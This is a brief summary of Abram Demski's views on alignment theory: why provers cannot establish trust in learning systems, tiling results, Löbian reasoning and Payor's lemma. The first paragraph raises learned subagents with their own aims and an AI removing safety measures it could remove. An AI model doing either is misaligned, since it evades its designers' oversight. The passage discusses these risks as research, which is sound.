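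Abram Demski doubts that self-modifying provers and programs can establish trust in systems that learn. One proposal was to fix the top level of a learning algorithm and let everything beneath it grow powerful. Demski replied that if people do not understand the algorithm that training produces, they cannot rule out that it contains agents with their own aims and views on self-improvement. A proof about what the system eventually converges to would not rule this out either, because interesting learning systems take too long to converge. He also thinks safety measures should be ones the AI would keep even if it could remove them, because otherwise its designers have to keep preventing it from doing so.

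Demski has lost interest in the Löbian version of the problem. He thinks results about probabilities can be strong enough. He would rather prove that a whole system has some safety property and keeps it through self-modification than require a proof for every action. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, and hopes to use Payor's lemma there. He says tiling results are a long way from giving engineers advice that isn't already obvious.
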